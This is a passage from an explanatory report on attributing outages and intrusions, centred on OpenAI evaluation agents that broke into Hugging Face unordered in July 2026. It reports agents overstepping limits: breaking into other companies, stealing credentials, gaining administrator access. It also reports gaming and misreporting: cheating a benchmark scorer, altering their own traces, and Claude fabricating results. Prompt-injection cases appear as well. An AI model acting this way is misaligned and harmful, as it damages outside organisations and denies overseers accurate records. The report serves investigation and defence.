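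In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had already made the market nervous, and buyers were becoming scarce by mid-afternoon. After a trading program began selling contracts worth over $4 billion, traders who profit from price differences between markets spread the disruption to other venues within minutes.

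The regulators could investigate in this detail because they had records of individual orders and could find out which firms had placed them. According to Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, the final report also examined the order books (lists of offers to buy and sell) for selected shares and funds. Even so, the reconstruction took almost five months, and the regulators later required a common audit trail across the share markets.

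In the terms of the invented outage, the regulators had a joined trace that led back to an ordinary instruction, but they still did not have a full explanation. In April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the US Justice Department and the CFTC charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his home in west London, with fraud and market manipulation. The CFTC alleged that he had used a program to place large sell orders above the market price and keep moving them so that they would rarely be filled. This practice, called spoofing, misleads other traders and their programs into believing that many people want to sell. Sarao pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016.

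His guilty plea established that he had deceived the market, but not how much he contributed to the crash. The CFTC alleged that his orders had added to an imbalance between sell and buy orders that contributed to the fall. That is plausible in a market already short of buyers. But he used similar methods on many other days when the market did not crash, and the selling program and the loss of buyers could have been enough on their own. Nobody can rerun that afternoon without his orders to see whether the market would still have crashed, and any simulation would have to assume how hundreds of other firms' programs would have reacted.

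If Sarao's orders did trigger the crash, it was a mixed case, although he profited from small price movements and may not have wanted a crash. An investigator who looked only at completed trades would have missed most of the evidence, because spoofers intend to cancel their orders before they become trades. The same could happen in the invented outage if investigators kept the successful logins and orders but discarded the cancelled ones.

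### The US outages of 12 to 17 November 2026

The most recent case is a series of outages at separate organisations. Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) collected the early explanations for most of them, and *Tech outage wave reaches US government, Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026) reported what the NSA and Apple said about theirs. The table leaves the cause open where the accounts below give none.

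| Date | Organisation | What happened | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Email and other services failed | A hidden software defect left most gateway servers unresponsive |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Flights stopped nationwide for four and a half hours | A newly installed router in Arkansas |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Transactions slowed and some banking services failed | A software bug in the bank's own equipment |
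| 16 November | United Airlines | About 150 flights were delayed | None beyond a "technology failure" |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network ran poorly | Routine maintenance, according to the NSA |
| 17 November | Apple | iCloud and Apple Pay were disrupted | An internal update, according to Apple |

Major outages on four weekdays in a row made people suspicious. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose an outage of this size normally happens on one weekday in ten. If outages are independent, the chance of four in a row is 1 in 10,000. If something had raised the rate to one weekday in two, the chance would be 1 in 16. The clustering is therefore evidence of a common cause, which could be an attack or something non-malicious that affected many organisations at once. Journalists also report small outages more readily after a few large ones, which makes a cluster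 look denser.

One possible common cause is hurried patching. AI tools have been finding software flaws faster, and companies have to install the fixes. Microsoft fixed about 1,400 security flaws in its October 2026 update, compared with about 170 a year earlier, according to Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*. Clayton, the intelligence director, attributed the NSA outage to patches for a flaw in PHP, a programming language used to run websites, and said that people had found the flaw using AI. The Record wrote that it was still unknown whether AI had found the flaw, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). The same article relays a Nextgov/FCW report in which two unnamed people said that most of the outages seemed to be linked to rapid patching with AI.

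Patching explains some of the outages better than others. The NSA called its work "scheduled routine maintenance", which is hard to reconcile with an urgent fix, though it could have applied the patches during maintenance it had already planned. The FAA's router was new equipment, and Microsoft blamed a hidden defect that appeared during planned maintenance. Organisations may instead be changing their systems more often for many reasons, which would explain more of the outages but is harder to test.

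On 18 November, Clayton told a committee of the House of Representatives that these were "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes" and "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack", according to The Korea Times' *As criticism mounts, Trump administration says tech outages not coordinated* (2026). He qualified this with "based on what we know today", speaking six days after the Microsoft outage and one day after those at the NSA and Apple. Ruling out a coordinated or state-sponsored attack also leaves open the possibility that a lone criminal caused one of the outages. The FBI's deputy director went further at the same hearing and said there was no sign of malicious cyber activity in any of them, according to Reuters' *‘Malicious’ activity not behind US tech outages, say security officials*.

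Officials published much less evidence for these conclusions than Spain did for its own. The testimony Reuters quoted does not cover which systems investigators had searched, what they had looked for or which logs were missing. Apart from Microsoft's technical account of its own outage, the public explanations that week were mostly a sentence or two from the operator or an official. The officials may have seen much better evidence, particularly about the NSA's own network, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the officials' confidence came from it.

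Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, said he was 98% confident that adversaries were not responsible, which is odds of 49 to 1 against an attack. Nobody can tell how much the evidence contributed to that figure without knowing his starting odds. If he had started at 4 to 1, the evidence would have multiplied the odds by about 12. If he had started at 99 to 1 because most outages are accidents, the evidence would have pointed slightly towards an attack.

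Senator Chuck Schumer asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge the assumption that the outages were ordinary, and to report by 1 December. Such a team could help if it had access to the records behind the official explanations. According to ITPro, the research firm Forrester also considered the outages "ordinary failures inside extraordinarily complex systems", but its argument is about how complexity builds up in organisations and doesn't depend on evidence from the affected systems.

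### Outages that involved AI agents

None of the investigators or operators in these five cases attributed an outage to interacting commercial AI agents. The flash crash comes closest, because many firms' programs reacted to one another, but those programs followed fixed trading rules. The AWS failure also came from programs interacting, but they all belonged to one company.

The cause of at least one outage involving an AI agent is disputed. In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that a December 2025 interruption to an AWS service followed changes that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make, and that the tool had decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was human error, because the tool's user had overly broad permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any other tool.

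Both accounts can be true. An agent may choose a destructive action that it could only carry out because a person had set the permissions badly. To judge how much the agent contributed, an investigator would need its trace and the record of who set the permissions. Even if the newspaper was entirely right, this would not be an emergent agent failure, because the case involves one agent working inside one company.

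If the accounts of hurried patching are correct, AI also had an indirect role in November 2026, when AI tools found flaws, people rushed to fix them, and some of the fixes broke things. That would be an ordinary fault under the five explanations, since the agents did not bring down the services by interacting. The Microsoft outage also broke the connectors between Microsoft's services and OpenAI's and Anthropic's products, according to Protos. AI agents that depended on those connectors may therefore have produced a burst of errors that morning, and an investigator who didn't check the times could mistake those errors for the cause of the outage.

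The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that interacting agents have never caused an outage. Investigators could only have found such a case if someone had kept the agents' traces and combined them across companies. The officials' statements about the November 2026 outages, as Reuters reported them, do not mention anyone examining agent traces. If agents had contributed to one of those outages by sending too many requests, the operator would probably have recorded a traffic surge or a server with too little capacity.

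## Intrusions by AI agents that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. This is the best documented undirected intrusion so far. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion but did not know who was behind it, while OpenAI had the agents' records but did not know that they had attacked Hugging Face.

### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

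Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then the company had a record of more than 17,000 events, in which an intruder ran code on a server that processes datasets, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. It had also closed the entry points, replaced the affected credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to law enforcement.

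Its engineers had correctly concluded that an autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole intrusion. They also noted that it seemed to use a harness (the software that lets a model act) meant for security research, which was close to the truth. But they did not know which model was involved, or that a developer was testing its own models with some safeguards turned off. They considered a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards, or a freely downloadable model without restrictions. Either would suggest an attacker who had picked a model for the job.

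Calling the intruder an "attacker" was a reasonable guess. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a review by a community of security chiefs, calls the incident the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack, so investigators had no earlier case to compare it with. But the guess may have affected how they read other evidence. The disclosure separated real damage from "decoy activity", and a decoy implies an intent to mislead. According to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, the agents had scattered harmless benchmark code around the network that closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. Some of the supposed decoys may have been this code.

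Hugging Face had better evidence than most victims. While shutting the intruder out, it recovered logs from a machine outside both companies that the agents had used as a launchpad. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline published on 27 July, draws on these logs. Its summary, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, gives about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, which Hugging Face's engineers matched with logs from their own platform. But a list of commands doesn't show what task the agent had received.

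### How the two inquiries met

OpenAI says that it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected its own data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts the first contact on 16 July, based on a talk that OpenAI gave in August.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual requests from accounts connected with an internal package server, which OpenAI's agents could use to install software. Investigators traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. They also found that the agents had been storing files in a customer's account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They had not yet found anything linking the activity to Hugging Face.

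The next day, the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted the company so that it could replace them. Hugging Face said it had already replaced two of them because of an intrusion into its own systems. It also reported that the name of OpenAI's package server and the same Organization 1 account had appeared in its investigation.

The server name is the strongest of these three matches, because an unrelated intruder would have had little reason to use the name of an OpenAI package server. The password for the Organization 1 account had been public, so an unrelated thief could have found it too. The same may be true of the two credentials, because OpenAI does not specify whether they were among those exposed on the public internet or those the agents took from inside Hugging Face. Together, the matches made it very likely that the two companies were investigating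 the same event.

But the three matches did not show who had started the attack. An outsider could have broken into OpenAI and used its systems to attack Hugging Face, leaving the same matches. To rule this out, OpenAI had to look at what its agents had been doing and why.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI let three outside researchers study its agents' records. Two work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 traces with chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another on the package server.

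OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. Hugging Face saw only the effects and wrote about "the agent", as if there were only one. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that OpenAI was running without its usual cyber safeguards.

Each agent had started with a task from ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit a flaw in a piece of software. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a secret string. Each agent was told to use only one particular flaw, but according to the benchmark's creators, about 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited that way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

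Hugging Face inferred that the agents had come to steal the benchmark's solutions. The only customer content they had accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, CyberGym. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the chains of thought and messages that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret strings for their tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the strings. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the strings.

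A victim could hardly have discovered this, because the five datasets would interest an agent looking for solutions about as much as one looking for clues about the scorer. The choice of datasets therefore gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two motives. The evidence that distinguishes them is a mistaken belief recorded only in OpenAI's data.

For attribution, whether a person ordered the attack matters more than the disagreement about motive. The original prompts contained benchmark tasks and an instruction to use only the named flaw, which is hard to read as an order to break into another company. However, many agents then received assignments from other agents. One agent, which had taken over from an earlier agent with the same task, sent out hundreds. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that originated with it, although other agents led the attack on Hugging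 Face.

The chain of instructions behind a command is therefore longer than it would be for a single agent. Someone tracing a command on a Hugging Face server might find a message from one agent, then another agent's request, then a benchmark task, and finally the OpenAI employees who started the evaluation. The employees gave the first instruction, but agents gave the order to attack.

A mixed case, in which a person planted a message for the agents to act on, is harder to exclude. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent action that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their dataset wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. The rest may come from agents whose traces they did not have, and nothing suggests that a person wrote any of them. But a single message can matter a great deal. The search for Hugging Face credentials seems to have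 begun when one agent asked the others about them, and the researchers found that agent's reasoning in its trace.

Records from outside OpenAI agree with these traces on the timing. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a threat-intelligence company describes two public repositories that the agents used for storage. It found 544 objects there and retrieved 510. The uploads ran from 17:01 UTC on 11 July to 01:38 on 12 July, less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. In the traces, an agent first ran commands on a Hugging Face server at about 16:00 on 11 July, and a large share of the agents stopped at about 01:30 the next morning.

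Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many agents stopped at once, but think an external process probably ended their runs. Someone who had seen only the repositories might have concluded that the intruder had found what they wanted or had stopped for the night.

### The package server outage of 4 July

A week before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had already caused an outage inside the company. The package server became unavailable late on 4 July, which OpenAI attributes to sustained, high-volume activity by agents. After an alert the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories, added scripts that could run commands on the server, and changes to its configuration. Agents had gained administrator access on 26 June.

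At most companies, responders who found all this after an outage would suspect a human intruder. OpenAI's responders had an advantage because they had investigated the server a week earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool had detected a scan of the internal network, and the responders had traced it to agents in an ExploitGym evaluation. The on-call staff advised then that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

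Of the documented cases, this is the closest to an emergent agent failure, because many agents overloaded a service they shared and nobody appears to have intended the outage. But it also involved a break-in, and the agents all belonged to one company, so OpenAI did not need anyone else's records to find out whose they were.

OpenAI does not say how much of the load came from messages between agents, how much from attempts to gain more access and how much from ordinary package downloads, so outsiders can't tell whether this was an emergent failure. If most of the load came from downloads, the server may have been too small for the number of agents. If most of it came from messages, the interaction between agents brought the server down.

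The explanation of this outage rests almost entirely on OpenAI's account, because outside researchers saw very little of the evidence. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a new package server, which did not have the agents' earlier messages. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, but Wijk and colleagues saw no messages from the days before the switch and only one trace.

### Signs that the intruder was a machine

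Hugging Face's engineers recognised an AI system before they knew whose it was. The signs they and the post-mortem's authors describe include the following:

- The intruder worked very fast and did many things in parallel. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the incident, counts 17,613 actions in less than five days. The technical timeline, as quoted by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, describes thousands of small automated decisions made from short-lived sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments.
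- It repeated actions that had already succeeded, probably because parallel copies lost track of what the others had done.
- Its skill was uneven. It would make a clever technical move and then send malformed or pointless commands.
- Its activity filled logs with thousands of lines of invented, incoherent text.
- It left encryption keys behind, which helped the defenders to read its material later.
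- It used Hugging Face's own infrastructure to help control the intrusion. The post-mortem, as iTnews reports it, considers this so inefficient that no human would have done it.
- It changed tactics when an attempt failed. Business Standard's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* contrasts this with traditional malware, which usually follows fixed instructions.

Some of these signs are weak on their own, since human intruders also leave keys behind and simple scripts can send thousands of requests. The signs are more convincing together, because a person at a keyboard could not work at that speed and a fixed script would not adapt to its failures.

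The signs also made the clean-up harder. Rob Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem and asks readers to discount his enthusiasm for it, writes for SANS, a security training organisation, that the logs contained agents' monologues as well as real evidence. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because its responders could not reliably tell benchmark code from real rootkits. Rebuilding removes the danger, but it also destroys any evidence on the machines that nobody has copied.

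None of these signs shows whether a person was directing the agents. If a criminal told a group of agents to break into a company and then left them alone, the intrusion would be just as fast and repetitive, and the logs would probably contain the same nonsense. To use invented figures, suppose an investigator starts with odds of 10 to 4 to 1 for a person working by hand, agents that a person directs, and agents that nobody directs. If these signs appear in 1% of the first kind of intrusion, 70% of the second and 80% of the third, the odds become 0.1 to 2.8 to 0.8. The probability of a person working by hand falls from 67% to 3%, but agents that a person directs are still 3.5 times as likely as agents that nobody directs, compared with 4 times before.

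People do use AI agents to carry out intrusions. VPN Central's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes a campaign in which the attacker appears to have left much of the planning and technical work to an AI agent. According to this second-hand account, the investigators worked from agent logs they had recovered. Such logs can include the attacker's prompts, which would show who gave the order.

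The intruder's goals may be a better clue than how it behaved. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face engineer who worked on the technical timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. It had also used previously unknown software flaws to look for material about a benchmark. This fits what one expert interviewed in *Signals in the Noise* expected, that an autonomous AI might use state-level skill for trivial goals. But a spy also avoids breaking things, and a person who wanted a better benchmark score could have ordered the same theft. The target narrows the search to people or systems with an interest in the benchmark, which would have included every company testing its models on it.

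According to iTnews's account of the post-mortem, the signs might also fail as models and the software around them improve, or when experienced people direct the agents. The post-mortem describes malformed commands as routine agent noise, but the invented text as specific to this attack and a possible sign of faults in the software that ran the agents. An investigator who relied on incoherent logs to identify agents could therefore mistake a better-built agent for a person. An attacker could also add nonsense to the logs to make an intrusion look like an agent's accident.

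### How long operators took to notice

Hugging Face cut off the intruding agents on 13 July, two days after they first got into its production systems. OpenAI took nine days to recognise that the agents were its own. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its agents had also broken into other organisations. Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model carried out the breaches during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April.

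The table lists these cases with the earlier events at OpenAI. The delay is the time from the start of the event to the date the operator recognised what its agents were doing.

| Event | Start | Operator's recognition | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages on OpenAI's package server | 12 May | About 26 May | About 2 weeks |
| Agents gain administrator access to the package server | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days |
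| Agents make the package server unavailable | 4 July | 5 July | Up to 1 day |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Agents take control of an internal OpenAI cluster | 19 July | 19 to 20 July | About 1 day |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | By 30 July | At most about 4 months |

Anthropic may have recognised its breaches well before it disclosed them, so the delay before disclosure is an upper limit on how long it took to notice. The OpenAI dates are more precise. OpenAI noticed within about a day when its agents disrupted a server or made unusual requests on its own systems. It took longer when they used existing access without disrupting anything, or when the damage was at another company. Five events at one company are too few to establish a pattern, but this one would make sense, since companies monitor their own systems more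 closely than other people's.

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion. An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board in late May, and on 27 June responders connected the board with an ExploitGym evaluation. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the board or understand its significance. The company resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and agents started a new board the next day.

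When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, OpenAI already knew that its agents had broken into one server during a cybersecurity evaluation. That alone did not show that they had attacked Hugging Face, but it was a reason to check the agents' outgoing traffic as well as the safety of OpenAI's data. OpenAI's account does not describe any such check before the alert of 19 July.

The Indian Express article *How did OpenAI's agent swarm hack Hugging Face?* says that Meta and Moonshot AI have also reported hacking incidents, but gives no dates. Wijk and colleagues cite an incident report from the UK government's AI Security Institute as evidence that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. These cases make it less likely that the Hugging Face intrusion was peculiar to one OpenAI model, but they don't show how often such incidents happen.

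### What the published cases leave out

OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face intrusion partly by luck. The alert of 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, and the company says this activity did not contribute to the intrusion. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems that day, the company might not have found the Hugging Face credentials for some time, or at all. The police report would then have concerned an unknown attacker, and anyone counting the causes of intrusions would probably have recorded a directed attack.

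Some older cases may have ended that way. If so, the published record contains too few undirected intrusions and too many directed attacks, and investigators who base their prior odds on it will overestimate the chance of an attacker. The delays in the table are also biased, because they include only events that the operator eventually recognised and omit intrusions not yet traced to their operator, whose delays are still growing.

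The published cases also come mostly from tests in which developers reduce safeguards to see what a model can do. Wijk and colleagues think it likely that OpenAI's cyber safeguards would have blocked many of the actions in the attack, though they did not test this. Commercial agents that book deliveries or buy hotel linen would usually run with safeguards, and their tasks do not involve breaking into software. But there are far more of them, and it is possible that nobody is studying their traces. The case reports show that an undirected intrusion can happen, but investigators cannot use them to estimate how often commercial agents would cause one.

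The companies also decide what others learn about each case. OpenAI set the dates that Wijk and colleagues could investigate and could remove non-public information from their findings. The researchers were not asked to assess whether the agents had used the message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. They say they noted anything important that OpenAI removed, and OpenAI twice supplied more data after they pointed out gaps. But they acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions.

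The traces were so long that the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The researchers did not catch it lying, but are not confident that they would have. Some agents had also altered small parts of their own traces. The finding that no person ordered the attack is supported by the original prompts, more than a thousand agent runs and Hugging Face's independent records, so it does not depend on any single trace. It is much better supported than OpenAI's explanation of the 4 July outage.

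OpenAI also has an interest in the answer, because a company whose agents broke into another company without orders may be in a different legal position from one whose employees planned the attack. Schneier, a security expert, asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the US computer crime law, and suggests that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. In that case, Hugging Face would have had a Chinese server name, stolen credentials and signs of an AI intruder. If the Chinese company had not shared its traces, outsiders would have had little reason to believe that nobody ordered the attack, even if that were true.

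## What malicious code and its absence show

Victims of an outage can rarely read another company's agent traces, so they usually begin by searching their own machines for malicious code. If they find none, someone will probably conclude that nobody attacked them. Finding none is stronger evidence for that conclusion the better analysts can search and the more attackers use malicious code.

### What analysts look for, and how they miss it

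Analysts look mainly for four things:

- destructive code, which deletes or encrypts data or stops machines from starting
- a command channel, through which an intruder's software takes orders from outside
- persistence, meaning anything that lets an intruder return after a restart or a password change, such as an extra account
- stolen credentials, which analysts notice when an account logs in from an unfamiliar place or does something its owner never does

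Of the four signs, only destructive code is enough by itself to explain why a service went down. The other three are evidence that an intruder had access, but an AI agent can leave such signs without being told to, as OpenAI's agents did.

A search can also miss malicious code. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage. The group's AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if one did, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Some of the group's software also froze security updates on the victim's machine, so the machine's own scanner would have kept using an old list of threats.

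Evidence can also disappear before investigators look for it. Engineers often restart a frozen server before examining it, which erases any code that existed only in memory. Some attackers also break in long before they act. *M-Trends*, a yearly report by the security firm Mandiant, warns that companies often keep logs for only 90 days, while an attacker may stay in their systems for over a year, according to *Mandiant's 2026 Threats Report* (2026). Investigators could then have a record of the outage but not of the break-in.

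Legitimate agents can also confuse the search for malicious code. *Codex Red*, by the security company Huntress, describes a developer who asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to deal with suspicious behaviour on his computer. Codex hid some symptoms, such as the loud fan, of a program that was secretly mining cryptocurrency, but it did not fully remove the threat. Its commands also made it harder for Huntress's analysts to sort out the real infection.

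### Four kinds of case

An incident can involve a payload without an adversary, an adversary without a payload, both, or neither, and each combination has a documented case.

| | An adversary intended harm | No adversary |
|---|---|---|
| **Payload present** | NotPetya, 2017: destructive code spread through an update to Ukrainian accounting software | Hugging Face, 2026: OpenAI's agents ran code on the company's servers and stole credentials to pass a test |
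| **Payload absent** | Volt Typhoon, disclosed in 2023: intruders used valid accounts and tools already installed on their victims' systems | Cloudflare, 2025: a change to database permissions produced a file that crashed the network's software |

NotPetya and Cloudflare fit the rule that malicious code means an attack and its absence means an accident. But NotPetya still misled people at first, because it displayed a ransom demand like ordinary criminal ransomware, though victims who paid could not recover their data. The British and US governments blamed the Russian military in February 2018, almost eight months after the outbreak. The code was strong evidence that someone had intended harm, but it did not immediately show who was responsible or why they did it.

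In the Hugging Face case, agents ran malicious code without orders from any person. Finding malicious code is therefore much better evidence that a break-in occurred than that a person intended one.

Finding little malicious code does not rule out a deliberate intrusion, as the Volt Typhoon case shows. US agencies and their allies identify the group as Chinese and state-sponsored. In 2024 they said it had kept access to some networks for at least five years and was preparing to disrupt critical infrastructure in a crisis. A search of those networks for programs that did not belong there would have found little, because the intruders mostly behaved like administrators. They did use malware to hide their traffic, but it ran on hijacked home and small-office routers that the victims could not have searched.

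Volt Typhoon shows that an adversary can enter a network and stay there without a payload, but no public account ties it to an outage. The December 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid comes closer to an outage caused without malicious code. Intruders cut off about 225,000 customers by opening circuit breakers through the utilities' own control software, using commands that an operator could have given. They also used malware to get in and to hinder the repair, so investigators had code to find.

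### How many intrusions involve no malware

The most often quoted figure comes from CrowdStrike, a security company that monitors its customers' computers. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) reports that 82% of the company's detections in 2025 were free of malware. The share was 51% in 2020, 62% in 2021, 71% in 2022, 75% in 2023 and 79% in 2024.

One of the report's examples is an attack that used only legitimate programs. A group that telephones law firms persuaded an employee to grant access through Microsoft's remote-help program, and within four minutes it was trying to copy files out with a file-transfer tool. When a firewall blocked that, the group switched to Google Drive.

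The 82% is a share of detections, not of all attacks, and it comes from the customers of one vendor, which sells products for catching intruders who use no malware. According to CPO Magazine, CrowdStrike once called an attack malware-free if its initial tactic wrote no file or part of a file to disk. That definition includes attacks whose malicious code runs only in memory, and it might include an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and installs destructive code later. If the company still uses it, an attack labeled "malware-free" can still carry a payload.

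CrowdStrike also publishes a threat hunting report, which covers July to June. In the 2025 edition, 81% of interactive intrusions, in which a person works directly inside the victim's systems, were malware-free (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The 2026 edition also includes automated attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026), so a malware-free share based on that wider count would not be comparable with the 2025 figure.

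By contrast, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found ransomware, which usually works by encrypting the victim's files, in 48% of breaches. Both figures can be right because Verizon counts breaches, CrowdStrike counts detections, and an intrusion that starts without malware can end with ransomware.

Investigators can use the two figures as rough bounds in the earlier example of an empty search, keeping its other assumptions. If 18% of attacks involve malware, finding none raises the odds in favour of an emergent failure from 4 to 1 to only about 4.2 to 1. If 48% do, the odds rise to 5 to 1.

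Neither figure describes attacks that cause outages. An attacker who wants to destroy something probably needs code more often than a thief does, so the share of these attacks that use malicious code could be higher than 48%. But an attacker can also flood a service from hijacked machines, and then the malicious code is on those machines and the victim's search will find none.

### When the payload is ordinary text

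Companies that run AI agents also have to consider prompt injection. Scanners look for known malicious code or programs that behave suspiciously. A planted instruction is ordinary text, and an agent that follows it uses access its owner gave it, so a scanner may miss the attack.

This has already happened outside laboratories. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that in 2025 adversaries injected malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools at more than 90 organisations to generate commands that stole credentials and cryptocurrency. The company's announcement does not explain how anyone discovered the prompts, which an investigator would most want to know. If analysts found them by tracing the thefts, they would have missed organisations where an injected prompt failed or did something less noticeable.

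In July 2025, an outsider got a change into the public source code of an Amazon extension that gives programmers an AI coding agent, and Amazon shipped it in a release. The change contained a written instruction for the agent to wipe the user's files and cloud resources. According to AWS's security bulletin, AWS found the change in the code after outside researchers reported a possible problem, and a syntax error had kept the instruction from running.

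If the malicious text had run, a customer would have seen their own coding agent delete their systems. They might well have blamed the agent's judgement, as the Financial Times did in the dispute over Amazon's Kiro tool. AWS could have corrected that impression because the text was part of a released product with a public history of who had changed what.

Text on a web page usually has no such history. Suppose that in the invented outage someone plants a sentence on a supplier's page, one of Vendor B's agents reads it and starts cancelling and repeating large orders, and other vendors' agents react. By noon the sentence is gone. An investigator can still find it if Vendor B kept the full text that its agent read. If the trace contains only the page's address, the investigator will see only the version without the sentence. Finding nothing on the page is then almost as likely after an injection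 as after an accident.

If Vendor B recorded only the orders its agent placed, it has no input to search for prompt injection, so a truthful statement that it found none would not change the odds of an attack. Even the full input would not settle every mixed case, because a search for injected instructions would not detect a false price.

### The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed

Some attackers give their instructions directly to a commercial agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping it. The company confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and attributed the campaign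 with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

Searching for unusual malware would have done little to help these victims. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on freely available penetration testing programs, which security professionals use to break into a client's systems, with permission, and find weaknesses. A company that found such programs after an outage could not tell from them alone whether they had been used by a spy, a hired tester or an AI agent that had gone beyond its task.

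Anthropic could see more because the attackers' instructions passed through its service. People chose the targets and told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were doing defensive testing. They also made the main later decisions, approving the move from studying a target to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to reach further systems, and the final choice of data to take. Between these decisions, the attackers' software divided the work into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

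Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pattern of activity and from the speed and volume of the requests, which peaked at several per second. It also noted that the model took in far more data than it wrote, which suggests it was analysing stolen material rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

The report gives two examples of how little time the people spent. In one, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, the model worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. The operator's share of the time was between about 1% and 14%, while Anthropic puts the human share of the effort at 10 to 20%. The difference may come from work such as choosing targets, but the report does not explain how Anthropic measured effort.

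Several security researchers were unconvinced. According to CyberScoop, Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, described techniques that existing tools can carry out, and left outsiders little to check. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, calling the report "a marketing stunt". Murray (2025) wrote in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that many people in the industry found the AI's actual role unclear.

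If the model did only half of the work, the campaign would be a less important milestone, but it would still be a directed attack, because people picked the targets and approved the break-ins. The missing indicators are a bigger problem, because they left other possible victims with nothing to search for on their own systems and leave outsiders with no way to check the link to China, for which the report publishes little evidence.

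Anthropic's evidence is limited even if one trusts the company. Anthropic could see only what the attackers did with Claude, not any planning they did elsewhere. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. An investigator who reads in a trace that an agent broke into a server should therefore check the server's own logs for the break-in.

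### The logs that OpenAnalysis recovered

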